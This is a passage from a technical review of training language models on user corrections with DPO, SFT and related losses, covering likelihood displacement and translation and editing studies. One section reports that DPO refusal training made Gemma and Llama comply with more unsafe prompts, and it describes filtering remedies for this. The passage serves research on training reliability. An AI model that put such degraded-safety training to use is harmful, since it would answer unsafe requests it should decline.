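A higher score means the two responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the chosen one's probability falls more. The score simplifies an exact formula in which each product of two embeddings has its own coefficient. It sets every coefficient to 1 because they were mostly positive in real models. The theory also covers only the direction of change at a given moment, not a whole training run.

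To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, by CHES score. They trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the least to the most similar. Displacement increased with each step up in similarity, and in the least similar groups the chosen responses became more likely. When they ranked the same data by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small.

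This doesn't show that small corrections are safe, because the responses in UltraFeedback are separate answers to a prompt, not edited versions of each other. The CHES score also partly reflects length in such data, since it tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. A normalised version compares the responses' average embeddings instead of their sums. For a one-word correction, the two averages are almost the same, so the normalised score is close to zero, which is about as high as it can go when the averages are similar in size. Small corrections are therefore risky by this measure too. Edit distance fails as a general predictor because responses with very different wording can also have similar embeddings.

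### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Two refusals of the same request are an example of such responses. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers trained the models on 85% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

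After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and some of the probability shifted to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

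Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. None of these pairs came from a person's edits, and a team with a few thousand corrections would probably have too few left after discarding 85% of them. If most of the corrections are small, there may also be few pairs dissimilar enough to keep.

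### Does the probability go to the most likely answer?

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the effect to the way training pushes down the rejected response. A model turns scores into probabilities using the softmax function. Lowering an output's probability through softmax also raises the scores of all the others, and the most likely ones rise most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and one large training step pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The last token had only 1% to lose, so most of the first token's gain came from the second and third. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with.

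Researchers trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both members of a pair. Nearly all became less likely during DPO. The exception was the text made up of the model's most likely token at each position, given the chosen response up to that point. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

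Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot fully explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. The squeezing argument assumes a one-token response and a hidden embedding that training doesn't change. They prove that under these assumptions, the upward push on the chosen token always makes up for the squeeze. The two pushes' side effects on all the other tokens cancel, leaving a higher score for "14" and a lower one for "30". If each score moves by 1, the probability of "14" in the refund example rises from 10% to 34%. For "14" to become less likely, training must also change the hidden embedding.

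Ren and Sutherland answer in a later version of their paper that the two sets of conclusions agree well, and that squeezing becomes more complicated in real models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* goes further and uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. The proof does allow for squeezing, because the chosen and rejected tokens follow different texts after the first changed word, so their side effects need not cancel. It seems most plausible that changes in the hidden embeddings start the fall in the chosen answer's probability, while squeezing helps determine which answers become more likely.

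According to the squeezing account, the effect is usually weak at first when a model trains on corrections, because the rejected response is the model's own draft and starts out fairly likely. The effect gets stronger as training makes the draft unlikely, or if the developer trains a newer model on an old model's drafts. The probability taken from the draft goes to the most likely remaining answer, which may be "21" instead of "14".

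*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a more general explanation, tracing displacement to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implied reward. Z(x) was the only term that covered every possible response, and it cancels in the derivation of DPO. The loss for a pair therefore does not account for what happens to all the other responses.

### Changes to the loss

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term, which raises the correction's log-probability directly:

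loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen | x)

This term, weighted by α, covers every token of the correction, including the shared opening that cancels in the DPO loss. In the second run above, the DPO loss fell by 0.322 while the correction's log-probability fell by 4. With α above about 0.08, the same change would raise the total loss, so training would no longer push the model toward it.

DPO-Positive, the method that *Smaug* introduced, adds a penalty only if the chosen response falls below its starting point:

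loss = −log σ(β × [margin − λ × max(0, log π_ref(chosen | x) − log π(chosen | x))])

While the correction's probability is below its starting value, the method pushes it up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the original's probability down. Once the correction's probability is back above that value, the method is the same as DPO.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that raising the chosen response is not always right. If the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones, imitating those answers makes it worse. Their anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two versions. Writing Δ for a response's change in log-probability since training began, they are:

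- APO-zero: loss = −σ(β × Δchosen) + σ(β × Δrejected)
- APO-down: loss = σ(β × Δchosen) − σ(β × margin)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each push weakens as that response's probability moves away from its value at the start of training, whereas in DPO the two pushes always have equal weight. APO-zero suits a shop whose employees write better replies than the model does. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more.

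The next table applies these losses to the two runs, with α = 0.1 and λ = 5.

| Loss | Before training | First run (−41, −44) | Second run (−46, −52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.371 |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.893 | 4.574 | 4.971 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.474 | 1.463 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.124 | −0.170 |

With the SFT term or DPO-Positive, the second run has a higher loss than no training. APO-zero still gives it the lowest loss, because the original has fallen so far. Its protection comes from the next training steps, because at −46 and −52 it pushes the correction up about a third more strongly than it pushes the original down, and the imbalance grows if the original falls further.

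Another approach is to prepare the model before DPO. Ren and Sutherland first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would already be likely when DPO pushed their probability down. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat a normally trained model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. User corrections need this preparation less, because the model has usually just written the rejected text itself.

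*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several losses on the same data. Its method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with a clear gap in quality ratings, then plain SFT to the chosen responses of the closest pairs, about a tenth of the data. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO won 14.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after an adjustment for length, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 5.9% for IPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO 20.4%, so the advantage is less consistent than Pang and colleagues claim. They also measure closeness by quality ratings, not by the number of changed words. The refund pair has a tiny edit but a large gap in quality, so MixDPO would train on it with DPO.

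### The case for small edits

Pairs that differ widely also have a drawback, because a model learns their accidental differences too. *RLHF-V* gave this reason for correcting only the wrong segments. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested that reasoning on 32,000 prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4-turbo revised the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping most of the text. In another, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch. In a third, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The table shows the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints of each training run.

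| Source of the chosen response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer | −1.68 | +2.93 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer | −6.94 | −2.72 |
| GPT-4-turbo picks one of Llama's two answers | +0.56 | +0.02 |

The same strong model wrote the chosen responses in the first two rows, but training on its revisions did far less harm than training on its new answers. The log-probabilities of the responses behaved very similarly during training on these two datasets, so displacement alone cannot explain the difference in results. Revisions did worse than picking between two answers with plain DPO, but better with APO-zero. The results were milder on a second set of benchmark questions, where training on the revisions gave average gains of 2.77 with DPO and 4.39 with APO-zero. Even these "minimal" revisions differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average.

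Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put the argument into a formula, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(reward difference) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability distance + 1)

The difference in quality is measured with a reward model. The probability distance is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if a small change brings a large improvement. Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone, so datasets with smaller edits tended to give better results. When Huang and Goyal chose new pairs from the same pool of answers to maximise DCRM, performance improved again.

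The refund pair is excellent by this measure. Its edit distance is 1 and its probability distance is 2, so the denominator is 4. Llama-2's own answers in the study had average distances of 427 and 32, which makes the denominator about 460. For the same reward difference, the refund pair would score about 115 times higher. But the normalised CHES score ranks it among the most dangerous pairs. The DCRM study cannot show which score is right about pairs this similar, because its datasets had average edit distances of between 339 and 542 tokens.

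### Extra weight on the changed words

Preference pairs for grammar correction come much closer to one-word edits. In *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used human-corrected sentences as the chosen responses. For each rejected response, they used whichever of the model's own attempts differed most from the human version. Both responses correct the same sentence, so they usually differ by only a few tokens.

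Their method multiplies each token's log-probability by a weight before adding them up. For Llama-2-7B, the first token of each changed passage had a weight of 8, the other changed tokens 4, and everything else 1. The loss also requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by a fixed amount. In the refund pair, the shared opening would still cancel out, but "14" and "30" would count eight times as much as each closing word, so less of the training signal would come from pushing "days" in opposite directions.

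The results below are F0.5 scores, which combine the share of changes that were right with the share of errors found and give more weight to the first.

| Llama-2-7B after | CoNLL-14 test | BEA-19 test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.64 | 72.26 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.44 | 72.55 |
| SFT, then edit-wise optimisation | 68.95 | 74.75 |

Plain DPO had almost no effect on the model. Most of the gain on BEA-19 came from the weights, without which the score was 73.05. The model improved mainly by making fewer unnecessary or wrong changes, which fell from 1,450 with DPO to 1,111 on that test, while missed errors rose slightly. Liang and colleagues didn't report whether the chosen sentences became more or less likely, so it isn't clear how much of this has to do with displacement.

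Token weights can make DPO less effective on other data. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compared several weighting schemes on ordinary chat pairs, starting from a Llama-3-8B model that won 9.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. DPO raised the win rate to 38.5%. One weighting scheme, OTPO, raised it to 46.3%, but another, TI-DPO, raised it to only 10.1%.

The choice of rejected text had a larger effect than any of the weights. When Liang and colleagues used the writer's uncorrected sentence as the rejected response instead of the model's attempt, the BEA-19 score fell from 74.75 to 37.67, and the share of the model's changes that were right fell from about three quarters to a third. Leaving the sentence alone was the worse choice in every pair, and the model learned to make changes whether or not they were needed.

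## Is a correction best used as a preference, as an answer to imitate, or as both?

In the most direct comparison so far, using corrections both ways usually worked best, but all the users were simulated. Misra and colleagues trained one model with SFT on the corrections, with DPO on the preference pairs, and with the sum of the two losses. They also proved theorems about SFT, DPO, and a method they did not run, which learns to predict how much editing a draft will need. The theorems help explain why it matters whether users fix a whole draft or only part of it.

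### What the theorems guarantee

Each theorem bounds how far a trained model can fall short of the best model under the penalty, when the goal is to minimize editing rather than maximize reward. All three assume that the network can represent that best model, so any shortfall comes from the data.

With unlimited data, SFT reproduces the distribution of texts the user creates by correcting the original model's drafts. The quality of those texts depends on γ, the smallest chance that the user turns a draft into the best response. If the balance equation holds, editing shrinks the distance between the drafts and the best model's answers to at most 1 − γ times its original value. This distance is 0 if two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and 1 if they never give the same answer.

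If the distance is 0.8 before editing, the corrected texts are guaranteed to be within 0.08 of the best model's answers when γ is 0.9, but only within 0.72 when γ is 0.1. More corrections of the same drafts by the same user don't help, because they have the same faults. Misra and colleagues prove that the distance keeps shrinking if users correct the retrained model's drafts and SFT is repeated on the result. With γ at 0.1, however, it takes 22 rounds to guarantee a distance below 0.08, and each round requires about 23% more corrections than the one before.

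γ makes more sense as a rough measure of how much of the needed revision a typical edit completes than as a literal probability. Taken literally, it is the chance of reaching one particular text, which would be tiny for an email that could be written well in thousands of ways.

The guarantee for DPO doesn't contain γ. Suppose a user wants summaries to be brief, use bullet points and have parallel structure, and the drafts have none of these features. If the user fixes one feature at random in each draft, every corrected text has exactly one, and a model that imitates these texts perfectly will never produce all three. But in the preference pairs, the user prefers bullet points to paragraphs and short texts to long ones. A model trained with DPO can learn these preferences separately and combine them in a summary better than any in the log.

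*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found this pattern in a simple test. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 bold sections per answer. SFT on answers with fewer sections lowered the average. DPO raised it when the chosen answer had more sections than the rejected one, even if both had fewer than the model's usual answers. When both had three sections, the average barely changed, rising to 6.1.

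In exchange, DPO needs the balance equation to hold exactly and a log that covers the right kinds of text. If every email in the log is formal, a model can order all the pairs correctly and still be wrong about informal emails. The number of corrections required also rises steeply with the largest scaled margin that the model may reach. The predicted preference is close to 100% at all large margins, so they are hard to tell apart from the data. Raising the limit from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of corrections by nearly 900, if nothing else changes.

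Learning from editing cost doesn't require the balance equation. A second model learns to predict the cost of a draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with a low predicted cost. The theorem uses a pessimistic prediction, the highest cost consistent with the log, so that the model doesn't favor answers whose predicted cost is low only because nobody has tried them. The rarer good answers are in the original model's output, the more data the method needs. If the best model always gives 14 days and the original does so 10% of the time, the relevant factor is 10, but if the original does so once in a thousand answers, it is 1,000. Misra and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because it was too difficult to implement.

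### Strong and weak users

The experiments use two tasks from Gao and colleagues, summarising a document and writing an email from notes. The simulated user has a hidden list of preferences for each kind of source document. One list includes a question-and-answer style, for example, and another includes "skillful foreshadowing" and emojis. The model receives the document but must infer which list applies.

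Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the users. Each task had a strong user, who edited a draft to satisfy every preference on the list, and a weak user, who chose only some of the preferences to satisfy. The strong and weak users each supplied 20,000 examples for summarisation and 10,000 for email. Both would be satisfied with the same final text, but the weak user took smaller steps towards it.

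Every trained model then went through 200 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds. The strong user did all the editing in these tests, including for models trained on the weak user's corrections. The table gives the average edit cost, which is the Levenshtein distance in words divided by the length of the draft. The bandit in the last row switches between the trained models.

| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
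|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

An edit cost of 0.95 means the strong user was replacing almost the whole summary. These corrections are rewrites, so the results may not apply to edits as small as the one in the refund pair.

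SFT's results largely matched its theorem. It cut the cost of summaries to 0.54 with the strong user's corrections but hardly changed it with the weak user's. DPO did better than SFT on the weak user's data in both tasks, and on emails it did equally well with either user's data.

However, DPO did worse than no training on summaries with the strong user (1.08 against 0.95). A value above 1 means that the user made more changes than the draft had words. The theorem doesn't explain why more complete corrections should hurt DPO. Heavy rewrites may be very unlikely under the original model, which would make training on them less stable.

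In all the settings that Misra and colleagues tried, models trained with DPO or the joint loss produced unstable outputs, which tended to repeat until they hit the limit of 1,000 tokens. The researchers therefore cut off every method's outputs once they began repeating 200 consecutive characters. The costs in the table were measured after this truncation, so a real user of the DPO model would have had more to delete.

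How they chose settings may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. For each method, they kept the version that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out corrections. This tests imitation, and a model can do badly on it while writing drafts that need less editing.

### The joint loss

The joint loss adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which is one of the remedies for likelihood displacement. Misra and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for that term. On summaries, the joint loss did far better than DPO or SFT alone, and reduced the cost by 78% with the strong user's corrections.

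That gain is larger than would be expected from a compromise between SFT and DPO. As the formula is written, with an SFT weight of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, training starts by pushing the correction up 11 times as strongly as it pushes the draft down. The result is close to SFT with a mild penalty on the draft. The penalty may teach the model what to avoid, while the SFT term keeps the correction from becoming less likely. Misra and colleagues didn't report the probabilities that would confirm this. Some training software averages the SFT term over the tokens of a response, which would make it much weaker.

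The joint loss failed on emails with the weak user. Its cost was 0.49, the same as without training and well above DPO's 0.34. Misra and colleagues suspect a poor choice of weight. Even on summaries, the model sometimes applied the wrong list of preferences. It wrote questions and answers for a document where the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and an ordinary paragraph where the user wanted questions and answers.

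*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) later used a joint loss on pairs that a program made by editing records of an AI agent's steps. Training on most kinds of pair made the agent cheaper to run, but training diverged on one kind, so the SFT term doesn't guarantee stability.

### Choosing between trained models during use

A developer who doesn't know whether users are strong or weak can train several models and let the cost of editing decide between them. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Misra and colleagues used a standard method, the upper confidence bound, to choose between the SFT, DPO and joint-loss models:

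1. Use each model once.
2. Before each new request, calculate a score for every model: its average edit cost so far minus α × √(log t / N), where t is the number of the current round and N is how often that model has been used.
3. Let the model with the lowest score write the draft.
4. Record how much the user edits it, update that model's average, and go back to step 2.

The subtracted term is large for a model with few tries, which gives it another chance in case it was unlucky. Misra and colleagues set α to 150, roughly the average edit cost of the untrained model, and did not tune it. In this invented example, the costs are numbers of edits per draft and the averages stay the same throughout:

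| Model | Average cost | Score in round 31, after 10 tries each | Score in round 66, after 45 tries of the joint-loss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80 | −8 | −17 |
| DPO | 160 | 72 | 63 |
| Joint loss | 30 | −58 | −16 |

The joint-loss model wins round 31 easily. By round 66 its average is well established, and the bandit tries the SFT model again even though that model's drafts have needed far more editing. Some users receive worse drafts so that the bandit can keep comparing the models. If one model is always the best, the bandit will do worse than using that model alone, as it did on summaries.

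Misra and colleagues favour the bandit because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method across the four settings, at 0.159. The joint loss's gap was 0.161, and the difference between the two is much smaller than the variation between seeds. On emails with the strong user, the bandit's cost was slightly higher than that of any of the three models it was choosing from. Switching between models cannot, on average, do worse than the worst of them, so chance must have played a part, and small differences in the table deserve little weight.

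### A different simulated user

To see whether the lessons carried over to other users, Misra and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the user. The models had been trained only on Qwen's corrections.

| Method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
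| SFT | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Joint loss | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Bandit | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The amount of editing is lower in every case, including with the untrained model, because the new user edits less. On summaries with the strong user's data, the joint loss reduced editing to 22% of the untrained model's level with either test user. SFT reduced it to 57% with Qwen and 58% with Llama.

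This is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned Qwen's habits of phrasing, but weak evidence about new users in the ordinary sense, because both simulated users had the same hidden preferences. In the shop, the second user would be a colleague who also wants 14 days. Misra and colleagues reasonably point out that people in one organisation often share preferences, but they didn't test a user with different ones.

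Simulated users may also be easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar in style, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Those tasks involved conversation, not editing, but Gao and colleagues also saw artificial behavior when they simulated editing. When they asked GPT-4 to edit drafts directly, it changed every one, even those that already met the preferences, so they added a step to check whether any edit was needed. Their tests with people were small, and the three people who edited some outputs were told which preferences to apply.

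### Corrections by people

Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work, and I know of no direct replication. However, research on real edits has compared SFT and DPO.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used notes that doctors and scribes had corrected as part of their work. The training set had only 1,279 excerpts, from the records of seven physicians. Sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT) did better than DPO, which did better than imitating the corrections.

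SALT lines up the draft and the correction word by word. Training then raises the probability of words the user added or kept and lowers the probability of words the user removed. In the refund pair, it would raise "14", lower "30" and raise the shared ending after both numbers, whereas DPO pushes that ending up after "14" and down after "30". The penalty for a removed word is −log(1 − p), where p is the word's probability. It falls from 0.92 at a probability of 60% to 0.01 at 1%, so training gains little by making an unlikely word even less likely. The models were small by current standards, and it isn't clear whether the advantage would hold for larger ones.

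In translation, Berger and colleagues got their best results from SFT on the post-edits followed by preference training. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon where neither method helped much. The post-edits were corrections to the output of an older translation system, and the model the team wanted to improve was already better than that system. Editors usually repair a translation rather than redo it, so the corrected versions kept many of the older system's weaknesses.

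In one experiment, a model with 120 billion parameters was trained on 24,000 English–Hindi pairs, and another AI model judged its translations. SFT raised the share that passed seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the variation between test runs. DPO therefore doesn't always do better than SFT on partial repairs. These pairs were unusual because the model being trained hadn't written the rejected texts.

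Their own loss, StalePO, raised the share by 14.9 points. It adds two penalties to APO-down, which makes both texts less likely. One penalty applies if the model's original answer becomes less likely, and the other applies to changes in the probabilities at each token. Professional translators confirmed most of the improvement, with a gain of 13.8 points on 2,000 segments, but the share that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. On English–Turkish, the AI judge found a smaller gain of 4.6 points.

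A thorough correction can also be a bad text to imitate. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimate that over 45% of the edited notes from a medical transcription product contain information the model's input didn't support. A model that imitates such notes may learn to invent details such as test results.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-5.5 edit drafts of hospital summaries to match what doctors had written, then trained three models on the edited summaries with SFT. The trained models covered more of the doctors' content but also invented more. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid edits that the records didn't support before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and largely stayed as accurate as before. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients.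 In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model in nine cases.

Jeong and colleagues didn't test DPO, but there is little reason to expect it to avoid this problem. DPO learns from the difference between the correction and the draft, and the main difference may be an unsupported test result.

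### Which use suits which corrections

The joint loss is a sensible starting point for a mixed log of substantial corrections, provided that someone first removes additions the prompt doesn't support. The best way to compare the candidate models is to have users edit some of the models' drafts, because the probability a model assigns to old corrections is a poor measure of how much work it saves users.

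| Use of the correction | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | Complete corrections whose facts are in the prompt | Copies faults that users left in place and facts the model couldn't know |
| Preference (DPO) | Partial repairs of the current model's own drafts | Repetition, or a fall in the probability of good answers |
| Both (joint loss) | Substantial corrections, some complete and some partial | A badly chosen weight can cancel the benefit |
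| Separate treatment of kept and changed words (SALT) | Edits that leave much of the draft in place | Evidence from small models only |
| Lowering both texts while protecting the model's own answer (StalePO) | Old corrections that the current model has surpassed | Some loss of accuracy |
| Prediction of editing cost | Logs with varied drafts, where the amount of editing reflects quality | Misra and colleagues proved a guarantee but ran no experiment |
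| Bandit choice between trained models | Users whose editing habits are unknown in advance | Some users get drafts from the worse models |

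## Do careful human corrections improve answers to new inputs?

Training on careful human corrections usually improves a model's answers to new inputs of the same kind, but not by much. The clearest evidence comes from translation, where researchers can test a retrained model on sentences it has never seen. The people in these studies were mostly paid to correct text, often under written instructions. A busy employee's edits will be less consistent, so the shop will probably see smaller gains than these studies found.

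### New sentences from the same source

Berger and colleagues used post-edits from past competitions at WMT, a machine translation conference. The 7,000 English–German examples came from Wikipedia, and the 9,290 English–Russian examples from the localisation of Microsoft Office. In the test sets, editors had made about 36 changes per 100 words to the German translations and 17 to the Russian ones.

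They trained Tower Base, a multilingual language model, in five ways: SFT on the post-edits, IPO, dCPO, SFT followed by IPO, and SFT followed by dCPO. IPO's loss sets a fixed target for the margin, and dCPO is their name for that loss with an SFT term added. They chose IPO over DPO because a post-edit is always preferred to the text it replaced.

The table's scores for the test sentences come from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that estimates translation quality on a scale up to 100.

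| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower Base without training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

The large gain in Russian has little to do with corrections. Before fine-tuning, Tower Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the sentence it was given, so SFT mainly taught it the task. It is fairer to compare SFT alone with SFT followed by dCPO, which scored 0.56 points higher in German and 1.21 points higher in Russian, both statistically significant differences. Misra and colleagues also found that combining imitation with preferences worked well with simulated users.

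No people judged these translations. Berger and colleagues also used a smaller version of the same metric to decide when to stop each training run, which may have favoured the trained models and could be one reason the best of them score above the human post-edits. The two combined methods also scored best in both languages on MetricX, a separate metric, when it was used with reference translations. Without references, IPO alone did slightly better in German than SFT followed by dCPO.

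### How far the model's preferences moved

Berger and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the post-edits and to the machine translations they had replaced. SFT used only the post-edits, but it made both texts more likely. They share most of their words, so training that raises the probability of one tends to raise the other. In Russian, the probability of the original translations rose even more than that of the post-edits. In German, IPO alone made both texts less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

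On the German test pairs, SFT followed by IPO, a preference-training method, increased the post-edit's average lead over the original translation from 0.049 to 0.157 in log-probability per token. If both translations are 20 tokens long, a lead of 0.049 makes the post-edit about 2.7 times as likely as the original, and a lead of 0.157 makes it about 23 times as likely.

An average can hide many pairs that the model still orders wrongly, so they also counted how often the post-edit was the likelier text.

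| Model | German, training pairs | German, test pairs | Russian, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower Base without training | 55.1% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 57.9% | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| SFT, then IPO | 67.5% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| SFT, then dCPO | 66.8% | 69.3% | 68.4% |

The rise from 57.8% to about 70% is modest. Random guessing would score 50%, and the best German model still assigned a higher probability to the uncorrected translation in about three in ten pairs. The increase on the smaller Russian test set was not statistically significant.

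The best German model gained 12.4 percentage points on the pairs it had trained on and 12.1 on new ones, so nearly everything it learned about preferring post-edits also applied to new sentences. The low share on the training pairs may mean that training stopped early, or that many edits are hard to predict from the source sentence.

The study tested the second of the five levels of carry-over, a new input that needs a similar fix. The training and test sentences came from the same source, and the same system had translated them, so the translations probably contained the same kinds of mistake. Berger and colleagues didn't test other kinds of text, compare individual editors or collect corrections to the retrained model's translations.

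### Choosing the right term

The refund correction changes one number, whereas many of these post-edits changed a third of the sentence. A follow-up from Heidelberg University and the software company SAP is closer to the refund case. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) studies terms with several valid translations. SAP's dictionary has 27 German translations for "transfer". *Übergabe* can be a handover of goods, *Übertragung* a transmission of data and *Weiterleitung* the forwarding of a phone call. A model might learn from past corrections which translation a sentence needs, since the dictionary alone isn't enough to determine it.

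One study selected 123,518 training examples from several years of English–German post-edits. In each example, the machine had used one translation from the dictionary and the editor had replaced it with another. The study tested on 2,000 other sentences, half of which had such a correction. Picking at random from the dictionary would give the editor's term 24.9% of the time.

SFT on the corrected sentences raised the share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. The researchers then trained this model further with different combinations of four losses: SFT and preference losses on whole sentences, and the same two losses on only the tokens of the disputed term.

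Their preference loss resembles IPO but leaves out the reference model, because they didn't want to keep the new model close to the old one's term choices. The target is for the correction's average log-probability per token to be 2 higher than the mistake's. For the term alone, this means each token of the right term should be, on average, about seven times as likely as each token of the wrong one.

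In the next table, COMET is a translation quality score computed by a neural network, and ChrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the human post-edit.

| Further training | Right term | COMET | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 83.14 | 73.5 |
| SFT on terms | 56.1% | 82.74 | 72.3 |
| SFT on sentences and terms | 55.8% | 83.01 | 73.2 |
| SFT and preference loss on sentences | 54.6% | 82.65 | 72.2 |
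| SFT and preference loss on terms | 55.9% | 82.62 | 72.0 |
| SFT on sentences, preference loss on terms | 55.6% | 83.15 | 73.5 |
| All four losses | 56.3% | 83.03 | 73.0 |

The best combination added 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.6 from the first round of SFT. Only the last two rows show significant improvements in term accuracy. However, SFT on sentences and terms reached 55.8% without a preference loss, so the experiment is only weak evidence for training on pairs rather than on the corrected text alone.

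Training only on the terms significantly lowered general quality, by 0.4 to 0.5 COMET points. Of the four combinations that kept SFT on whole sentences, only the one that also applied the preference loss to whole sentences had a significant drop. That loss requires an average log-probability lead of 2 per token, which the model can't get close to when two sentences differ in only one term. A 20-token sentence would need a total lead of 40, almost all of it from a few tokens. The loss therefore keeps producing large updates, and the SFT term had only a tenth of the weight in this run that it had in the other three combinations.

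The researchers suggest another cause. Near-synonyms such as *Übergabe* and *Übernahme* probably have similar representations inside the model, and training it to separate them may disturb how it chooses other words.

After the first SFT stage, the model used some valid term 94.4% of the time, and in 34.4% of cases it repeated the mistake the editor had corrected. Some of its other apparent errors may be acceptable, because the company's translators also differ in their choice of terms. The study doesn't report how often two editors would choose the same term, so it's unclear how far above 56.3% a perfect model could score.

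A general model with the dictionary in its prompt did worse. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the right term in 43.5% of cases without the dictionary and 37.1% with it, although the dictionary raised its use of valid terms from 86.9% to 98.2%. The corrections therefore contained information about which term fits which context that the dictionary lacked. The researchers didn't try giving GPT-4.1 examples of past corrections.

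This is again the second level of carry-over. Of the 335 ambiguous terms in the test set, 97.8% also appeared in the training data, so only about seven were new. The result shows that a model can apply corrections of a term such as "transfer" to new sentences containing it. It provides almost no evidence about terms that no editor has corrected. The researchers also didn't test other companies' texts or later rounds of correction.

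### When similarity to a correction misleads

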